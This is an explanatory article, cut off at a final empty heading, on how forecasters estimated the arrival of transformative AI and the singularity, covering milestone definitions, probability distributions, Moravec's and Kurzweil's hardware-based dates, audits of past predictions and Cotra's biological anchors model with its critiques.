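# Predicting the singularity by the 2030s: how the AI safety community estimated when transformative AI would arrive

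## What was being predicted, and by whom

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence smarter than humans makes later events impossible to predict by ordinary extrapolation. In most accounts, it follows an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and their capabilities grow rapidly as a result. People have published predicted dates for decades. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Since about 2020, many of the predictions have come from people who worry about the risks of advanced AI, and many of their dates fall in the 2030s or earlier. These forecasters mostly date an earlier event that an observer could recognise, such as the full automation of programming, and argue separately about how quickly the singularity would follow.

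### The AI safety community

The AI safety community is a loose collection of people. Some work at research organisations such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, or in forecasting groups such as the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Others write on the web forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and some work at AI laboratories. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the group to the ideas of effective altruism (the attempt to do as much good as possible with limited resources), existential risk and AI safety. It treats forecasting as one of the main ways the group develops and spreads its views. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, describes members spread across the technology industry, academia and policy organisations.

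Much of this work developed outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by RAND researchers, found the forecasting literature mainly in blogs, forums and prediction platforms rather than in academic journals. A forecaster can revise a blog post within weeks, and several did, so a date from this community should be cited with the month it was published.

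The community never shared one forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that in 2021 Kokotajlo's median date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across most cognitive work) was 2029, while Lifland's was 2060. By January 2026 the two were colleagues with a joint model, but their forecasts still differed by four years, with Kokotajlo's at December 2030 and Lifland's at January 2035. The laboratories and independent researchers also disagreed. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%.

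### The milestones, from weakest to strongest

The least advanced milestone in common use is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this in terms of speed. An AC running on 5% of a company's computing power, with no human programmers, should do the work as fast as all the company's programmers would without AI.

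AI research requires the ability to write code and also what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has both. A company with a SAR would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. This milestone matters most for an intelligence explosion because, once it is reached, people are no longer needed to improve the systems.

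AGI extends the claim from one industry to cognitive work in general, and its definitions vary. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work" without specifying how much counts as most. Sarma and colleagues describe another approach that borrows tests from human psychology and gives each model a percentage, with GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems already qualified. For precise work, the AI Futures Project replaced "AGI" with Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system passes the project's test if it could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

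Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Unlike the other definitions, it is based on AI's effects rather than its abilities, so transformative AI has no fixed place in the order of milestones. Ajeya Cotra, who built an influential forecast of transformative AI in 2020, pointed out that machines could transform the economy by complementing human workers, without being able to replace them at every task, so transformative AI could come before AGI. Other forecasters count AI as transformative only if it causes a specific and very large jump in economic growth, which could happen decades after AGI.

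Superintelligence is the most advanced milestone. The AI Futures Project defines it as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters disagree about how long it would take to get there from the lowest milestone. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years. That leaves a 40% chance that it would not arrive within three years, so accepting his date for the Automated Coder does not commit a reader to a date for superintelligence.

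### Why a date needs its milestone

A 2022 forecasting tournament included superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly. The organisers' follow-up survey used stricter definitions. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance by 2070 to transformative AI, defined as a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous annual peak.

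So the same superforecasters can be accurately quoted as expecting advanced AI by 2060 or as thinking transformative AI very unlikely by 2070. The comparison is imperfect because the tournament rewarded accuracy and the follow-up survey did not. But Hadshar checked that the superforecasters who answered the follow-up had also given 2060 in the tournament, so a change in who was answering does not explain the gap. Academic AI researchers' answers also vary with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey, their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 69 years earlier than their median date for the automation of every occupation.

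It is also ambiguous what it means for a capability to arrive. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a system first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when society measurably changes. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so one shouldn't assume the same lag for AI. Still, an engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

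### A timeline is a distribution

Even for a fixed milestone, a single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date of arrival. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster assigns the following probabilities to when some milestone will arrive. The numbers are invented, but the shape of the distribution is typical.

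| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 12% | 36% |
| 2029 | 9% | 45% |
| 2030 | 7% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 72% |
| 2036–2045 | 18% | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2030. The distribution is skewed because arrival could be delayed for decades but cannot come earlier than the present, so the median is later than the mode. The average is less useful than either because it depends heavily on the last row. Moving that final 10% of the probability a hundred years later would raise the average by ten years without changing the forecast for the next two decades.

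A headline could read "Expert predicts superhuman AI in 2027" when the expert gave that year a 16% chance and gave 76% to something later or never. If a reporter asks for the expert's median the next month and is told 2030, a second headline can announce a three-year delay even though the expert's forecast hasn't changed.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published AI 2027, a scenario of an intelligence explosion. One of its contributors explained at the time, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year, that his median was already 2028, and that other team members had medians running into the early 2030s. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the forecast had been pushed back. The AI Futures Project objected that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared the old mode with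 the new model's output under median settings, and had attributed to Kokotajlo a figure that came from Lifland's settings. It also conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but they measured the change incorrectly. His median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

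Real forecasts are often more spread out than the invented one. In December 2025 Lifland put the Automated Coder at mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI has a mode of 2028 but only a 27% chance of arrival by then, with a median of 2030 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. He thinks that conclusion undersells the forecast but is less misleading than "four years" would be. That seems right about the upper end of the range, but "no idea" leaves out a strong claim about the lower end, a better than one in four chance of arrival within about three years, which many experts would reject.

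### Trends and judgement

Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* divides published dates into those that come from an explicit quantitative model and those that a person estimates after weighing the arguments. Forecasters who use a model usually extrapolate from something measurable that has grown steadily. Those who rely on judgment ask, for instance, whether current systems lack some essential ability, such as learning continually from experience, and how long developing it might take.

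The simplest trend forecast extrapolates AI revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would take about six years to grow 5,000-fold and reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, which puts AGI around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project, which made the calculation, admits that it is unclear what level of revenue would count as AGI. A threshold of $10 trillion would bring the date forward by more than a year and a half.

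The same difficulty affects the trend the community has relied on most, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether it would take a horizon of 100 years. The second threshold is 1,200 times the first, or a little over ten doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, it would be reached nearly three and a half years later. Measuring the trend can't settle which threshold to use. The forecaster also has to decide whether growth will stay exponential or become faster than exponential. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, exponential growth put the Automated Coder five years later than the faster growth he preferred.

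The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers' work. The project considers the level of uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder much less uncertain than the corresponding time horizon. However, the update combines three methods, and each author chose the weights by judgement.

Forecasters use their judgement again after running the model. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that it left out. Kokotajlo instead mostly deferred to the model, although its results conflicted with his intuition that automated coding could not be more than five years off. The group says it builds models because its best guess is that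 trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone.

### The Brier score

To compare records, forecasters need a measure that rewards honest probabilities. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The forecaster in the table gave 24% to arrival by the end of 2027, so the possible scores on that question are:

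no arrival: (0.24 − 0)² ≈ 0.06; arrival: (0.24 − 1)² ≈ 0.58

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The headline's imaginary expert, who was certain that transformative AI would arrive by the end of 2027, would score 0, the best possible score, if it did and 1, the worst, if it did not.

The calculation requires people to agree on whether a milestone has been reached, but some forecasters deliberately choose milestones that don't allow a clear yes or no. Ord's milestone is AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A commenter on his essay objected that people would argue for years about whether AI had met this definition. Ord replied that more precise definitions also have problems. A forecast for the automation of 99% of remote jobs can depend on how hard the last few are to automate, and some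 of those might stay with humans for reasons of legal responsibility, which has little to do with how long people have left to prepare.

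## Dates drawn from computer hardware, 1965 to 2012

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including the design of better machines. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He also thought its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and nobody could say how long that would take. Later forecasters based their estimates on a quantity they could measure, the price of computing.

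### From the retina to a calendar year

The forecasters estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, extended the trend in how much computing a dollar buys, and calculated the year when an affordable machine would match the brain.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes how his estimates changed over thirty years. In the early 1970s he was working on stereo vision, and his mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time, let alone the work of a whole nervous system. He compared the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion (10¹²) operations per second. The computers that AI researchers used then ran at about a million.

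For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started again from the retina, because its function was understood well enough to compare with a computer program's. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) gives a later version of the calculation. The retina sends the brain about a million signals about ten times a second, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such signal.

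1,000,000 signals × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. *Mind Children* gave 10¹³ because Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons in that book. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Both estimates assume that the rest of the brain computes roughly as the retina does, and Moravec called the extrapolation risky.

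For the price trend, Moravec's chart of 1974 had a transistor costing $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and 1 cent in 1970. That is a hundredfold fall every decade, or five years for each factor of ten. By the mid-1980s a workstation that ran a million operations per second cost tens of thousands of dollars. With that price rounded down to $10,000 in 1985, and the *Mind Children* estimate for the brain, the crossing year is:

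1985 + 5 × log₁₀(10¹³ ÷ 10⁶) = 1985 + 35 = 2020

Moravec's own answer, from a fuller plot of historical costs, was that a $10,000 computer would match the brain by about 2020 or 2030.

If the brain estimate is a thousand times too low, the formula adds fifteen years, five for each factor of ten, and gives 2035. If it is a thousand times too high, the date moves to 2005. If performance per dollar doubles every two years instead of every eighteen months, the original calculation gives about 2031.

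This tolerance for error is much of the method's appeal, but estimates of the brain's power differed by far more than a thousandfold. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in 1992. Some participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power grew tenfold every five years, computers would match the brain in 2007 by the first estimate and in 2042 by the second.

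The budget matters just as much, and changes in it explain most of the movement in Moravec's dates. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of Apollo could connect a million single-chip computers within about ten years, for a few billion dollars. When no such project appeared, he allowed about twenty years for a supercomputer, and by the mid-1980s he was forecasting a machine that cost $10,000. At his rate of progress, going from $3 billion to $10,000 adds about 27 years, whereas raising the brain estimate from 10¹² to 10¹³ adds only five.

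### Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky

Vinge relied largely on the same hardware trend to predict greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years, so Vinge added fixed limits, saying he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from a single computer program, but also from large networks that "wake up", much closer links between people and their computers, or biological improvements to the human intellect. If the highest estimates of the brain's power were right, he wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and the singularity might never come.

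The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, by 2029. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) dates the singularity to 2045. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) explains that Kurzweil treats biological evolution, technology and computing as one process. A key input to his model is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Armstrong and Sotala considered Kurzweil's own expertise to be the main evidence that the model was accurate.

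Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), added a feedback loop in 1996, when he was still a teenager. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AIs as capable as people then take over the research. After two years their speed doubles, so the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

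2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky argued that computing speed would become infinite four years after machines matched people, unless physical limits intervened. He arrived at 2021 using the computing speeds of the time and an estimate of the brain's processing power.

Some of Yudkowsky's other dates were earlier. Ben Garfinkel recounts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that until at least 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology to emerge suddenly, "no later than 2010", and to cause human extinction by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of why the institute was founded, and its first aim was to build an aligned superintelligence quickly enough to manage the danger. Around 2001 the best guess was that the institute's AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky later disowned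 this work, telling readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name.

### Enough hardware, no software

Even a computer as powerful as the brain needs the right program to produce transformative AI. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argued that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theory, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

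Armstrong and Sotala make the objection more general. People are fairly good at predicting progress that comes from steady work and money, but bad at predicting insights, which is why mathematicians seldom say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who predicts AI directly from Moore's law has to show that AI needs no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

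Moravec's *Mind Children* predicted that before 2010 a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second, his estimate at the time for the human brain. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, but nobody had a program that could make such a machine as intelligent as a person. In Moravec's defence, he had already raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion, and robotics researchers did not have access to supercomputers.

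Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, answers the objection by arguing that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. For decades, robotics researchers had only about a million operations per second to work with, because their computers became cheaper but not faster. Between about 1990 and the mid-1990s, those computers became a hundred times faster, and robots began to succeed at tasks that had been hopeless before, such as driving long distances at speed.

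That is decent evidence that slow computers had held robotics back. It doesn't show when intelligent machines will arrive, because finding the software could take two years or forty once the hardware exists. Vinge expected many false starts with the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The year when hardware matches the brain therefore looks more like an earliest date than a forecast of arrival. Even that may be too strong, since a better algorithm can do the same job with fewer operations. On one rough comparison, a modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Readers of *Mind Children* still disagree about whether its forecast of "human equivalence" in forty years, or about 2028, referred to hardware or intelligence.

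### What became of the dates

The hardware forecasts did well, but the forecasts of machine intelligence were less accurate. Katja Grace (2015), of the forecasting research group AI Impacts, compared computing prices with Moravec's extrapolation from the late 1990s. She estimated that a billion operations per second cost $3, while his graph implied about $1. At his rate of progress, that difference amounts to a little over two years.

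| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | As of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By the end of 2000 | Passed without it |
| Moravec, 1998 | Brain-level computing power in a cheap machine | 2020s | Still running |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Within thirty years (2023) | Passed without it |
| Vinge, 1993 | The same, as an outer limit | 2030 | Still ahead |
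| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Passed without it |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology | By 2010 | Passed without it |
| Yudkowsky, about 2001 | AI beyond human intelligence | 2005–2020 | Passed without it |
| Kurzweil | Computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Still ahead |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Still ahead |

Some of these misses are more damaging than others. Good claimed only that his machine was more likely than not, so one miss is weak evidence against his judgement. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology date left less room for error because it was only about eleven years away.

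### The first audit

A few famous forecasts are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Armstrong and Sotala had a much larger collection, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. Wang and Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave a 50% chance of human-level AI, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone had predicted only superintelligence, or something just short of human level, he used that date unchanged. Some cases required judgement, since "within thirty years" could describe a range or a deadline.

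Predictions that AI was 15 to 25 years away were the most common. Of the 62 predictions Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they counted as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed had clustered at a similar distance. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts showed no sign of doing better than anyone else, and that newer forecasts might well share the errors of the failed ones. Research on expertise had led them to expect this. Experts tend to perform well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and most people who predict the date of human-level AI never get that feedback.

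They also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive towards the end of their lives, in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which gave the law little support.

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument, for example. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecasters'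 field:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict AI 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others", though he warned that the data were incredibly sparse. The tendency is weak among AI researchers outside AGI, because almost as many of their predictions were more than 75 years out. The claim that a forecaster's background makes no difference looks wrong on these figures. The figures don't show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

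For AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, Grace's group also removed duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions that one person had made within ten years, and added predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. That left 65 entries. The median date by which forecasters considered AI more likely than not was 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's coding. For predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. The data again did not support the Maes–Garreau law. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive within their own lifetimes, older forecasters should expect a shorter wait, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was only −0.017.

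The cleaned data give limited support to the old complaint that AI is always twenty years away. Forecasters before and after 2000 predicted that AI would arrive in a similar number of years, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so there was little time for that number to change. All six predictions made before 1980 were more optimistic than the overall median wait of thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

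Those six may reflect who publishes predictions more than what researchers believed. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later, which would be expected if people with surprising views are keener to announce them. In the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as had published predictions by then, and most of the computer scientists who answered thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted the whole survey as one prediction in their dataset.

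## Biological anchors and later compute forecasts

Moravec estimated when an affordable computer could run a program as large as the brain, but he left out the computation needed to produce the program. A modern AI system learns its program from data, and this training takes far more computation than running the finished system. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, on the kind of computer that runs it would have taken tens or hundreds of years. That year Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, redid the hardware forecast based on the computation needed for training.

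Cotra's report, which most readers call Bio Anchors, estimates when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model that would count as transformative AI once many copies of it were running. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the LessWrong post announcing the report, Cotra asked readers not to circulate the key graphs in isolation, because many of the inputs were still changing. Even so, people working on AI governance were already using the report's dates by 2022, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI. Epoch suspected that few of them had read all 200 pages.

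### Six estimates of the training requirement

Cotra measured the requirement in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and assumed 2020 algorithms. The human brain is the one known example of general intelligence, so she looked for ways, called "anchors", to count the computation that produced it.

The simplest is a human lifetime. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had estimated that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, with 10¹⁵ near the middle. Growing up takes about a billion seconds, so:

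10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

That is only slightly more than the computation used to train GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) remarks that if intelligence took so little computation, OpenAI should have created it by accident while building the next model. Cotra raised the estimate to a median of 10²⁸, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

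At the other extreme, she counted all the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives the calculation as 10¹⁶ seconds, times 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment, times 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, which comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The figure of 10⁵ is roughly right for a nematode worm, and larger animals are too rare to change the total much.

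Most of the weight went to three anchors based on neural networks. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would be about ten times less efficient than the brain and so would need 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person takes in during one second. At about 10 FLOP per parameter (the adjustable numbers in a network), the model would have 10¹⁵ parameters. Researchers had already measured how the amount of training data should grow with the number of parameters, and from those scaling laws she obtained:

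training requirement ≈ 10³⁰ FLOP × effective horizon length in seconds

The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Someone playing a slot machine learns the result in a second, while someone who starts a company may wait ten years. Cotra did not know whether transformative AI would require a short or long horizon, so she split the range from one second to a billion seconds into three. The midpoints, on a logarithmic scale, are about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

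The last anchor uses the human genome. Evolution searched over compact genomes that code for large brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. The genome corresponds to only about 750 million parameters, but the horizon is long because testing each candidate means letting it develop and act. Cotra raised the estimate because nobody trains AI this way.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
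|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI and the weights from Astral Codex Ten. The two summaries disagree on the weights for the short and long horizons, which Epoch AI lists as 15% and 20%. In both, the weights add up to 90% because Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

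David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and objected mainly to this "ecumenical" approach (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). The anchors contradict one another, since at most one can be the right way to count. The discussion of his review describes an alternative that treats the estimates as measurements of one quantity and gives more weight to the more precise ones, which would produce a much narrower distribution. Cotra's mixture keeps the full spread of thirteen orders of magnitude, which seems more honest when nobody knows which anchor to believe.

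### Where the lines cross

The date comes from comparing what a developer can afford with what training requires:

affordable FLOP = spending × FLOP per dollar

required FLOP = R × 2^(−(year − 2020) ÷ h)

Here R is the requirement with 2020 algorithms, and h is the number of years better algorithms take to halve it. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year the two quantities are equal.

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP of computing in 2020, and she expected the price to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed to train a transformative model every two to three years.

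Take the medium-horizon anchor, with h at 2.5 years. In 2025 the two quantities are:

affordable: 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ × 2² = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

required: 3 × 10³⁴ ÷ 2² = 7.5 × 10³³ FLOP

The required compute is about 19 million times the available compute, a gap of 24.2 doublings. Growth in spending narrows the gap by 0.5 doublings a year, and cheaper chips and better algorithms narrow it by 0.4 each, for a total of 1.3. At that rate, the gap would close in 18.6 years, during 2043. But spending would reach its ceiling of roughly $400 billion before then, which delays the date to 2044.

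Changing only the halving time for algorithms gives these dates:

| Algorithms halve the requirement every | Crossing year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 2046 |
| 2.5 years | 2044 |
| 16 months | 2038 |
| 12 months | 2036 |
| 7.6 months (a threefold gain each year) | 2032 |

Cotra also limited how far algorithms could improve in total. The calculation omits those limits, so the faster rows show the earliest possible dates. Even so, the table explains much of how the forecast later changed. Cutting the halving time from 2.5 years to one brings the date forward by eight years. The biological estimate of the training requirement would have to be a thousand times smaller to have the same effect.

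The full model ran this comparison across the distribution of requirements. It gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. She thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high, because regulation or another bottleneck could cause delays, and its long-term ones too low, because researchers would find approaches other than scaling up 2020 methods.

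Alexander tested the result by changing several inputs at once. He reweighted the anchors, cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in chip prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift is limited evidence that the forecast is robust, because the changes partly offset each other. Faster algorithmic progress pulled the date forward, while lower spending and more expensive chips pushed it back.

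### Whether biology constrains the answer

Yudkowsky wrote his reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), as an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec presenting *Mind Children* in 1988. Yudkowsky's main objection was that we can infer nothing about a machine's computation from the brain's. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody infers that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they presumably use computation in completely different ways too, and that the comparison looks reasonable only because we understand so little about either.

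Karnofsky answered that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if watts behaved as computation does. That would require AI performance to improve steadily as power use rose, machines to be approaching the brain's power consumption just as they began to succeed at vision and speech, and no better measure to be available. This is a good argument for tracking computation. It is a much weaker argument that the amount needed for transformative AI is close to the brain's, and the anchors' estimates of that amount differ by a factor of ten trillion.

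In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky acknowledged most of the specific weaknesses he had heard about but still found the method useful. Training one enormous model with existing techniques is a crude way to build transformative AI, and a cleverer approach would get there sooner. The date when someone could afford the training is therefore a kind of upper limit, which Epoch AI calls a "soft upper bound". But Cotra also saw arguments for treating the date as a lower limit, and used it as a central estimate. Treating 2050 as a latest date means setting those arguments aside.

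Yudkowsky's second objection concerned algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computing power required every two or three years, then they improved about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. Someone with the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computing power should therefore have been able to match anything deep learning had achieved by 2021. That is plainly false, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers. He expected AGI to come from a method nobody had yet thought of, which would use computation in a completely different way.

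The replies on LessWrong conceded part of this. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range over which extra computation helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range. Paul Christiano, who had helped with Cotra's report, had commissioned the comparison of chess programs that found a fiftyfold reduction in the computing power needed since 1995. He pointed out that the reverse test gives a very different answer, because the old methods basically cannot reach the standard of 2015 with any amount of computing power. There is therefore no single rate of algorithmic progress, since the result depends on whether one measures how little computing power new methods need for old tasks or how much old methods would need for new ones.

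Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that computation still deserves most of the attention, because researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment. Karnofsky added that deep learning had dominated for nearly a decade, so he doubted any confident prediction that something else would replace it by 2040. Yudkowsky accepted that an unknown method might not be found until after Cotra's date. On balance, he still thought new ideas would bring AI sooner, and said his own behaviour implied a median estimate well before 2050.

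He also noticed that Cotra's model, built in 2020, pointed to 2052. That almost exactly fits Platt's law, the half-serious rule that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Karnofsky suspected that people who saw the law in a chart of old forecasts were ignoring the outliers. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to the data and agreed that the law did poorly when every forecast was included, although it looked passable once he removed all dates after 2100. The coincidence is a reason to be suspicious of Cotra's forecast, but it cannot show which of her inputs was wrong.

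### Davidson's semi-informative priors

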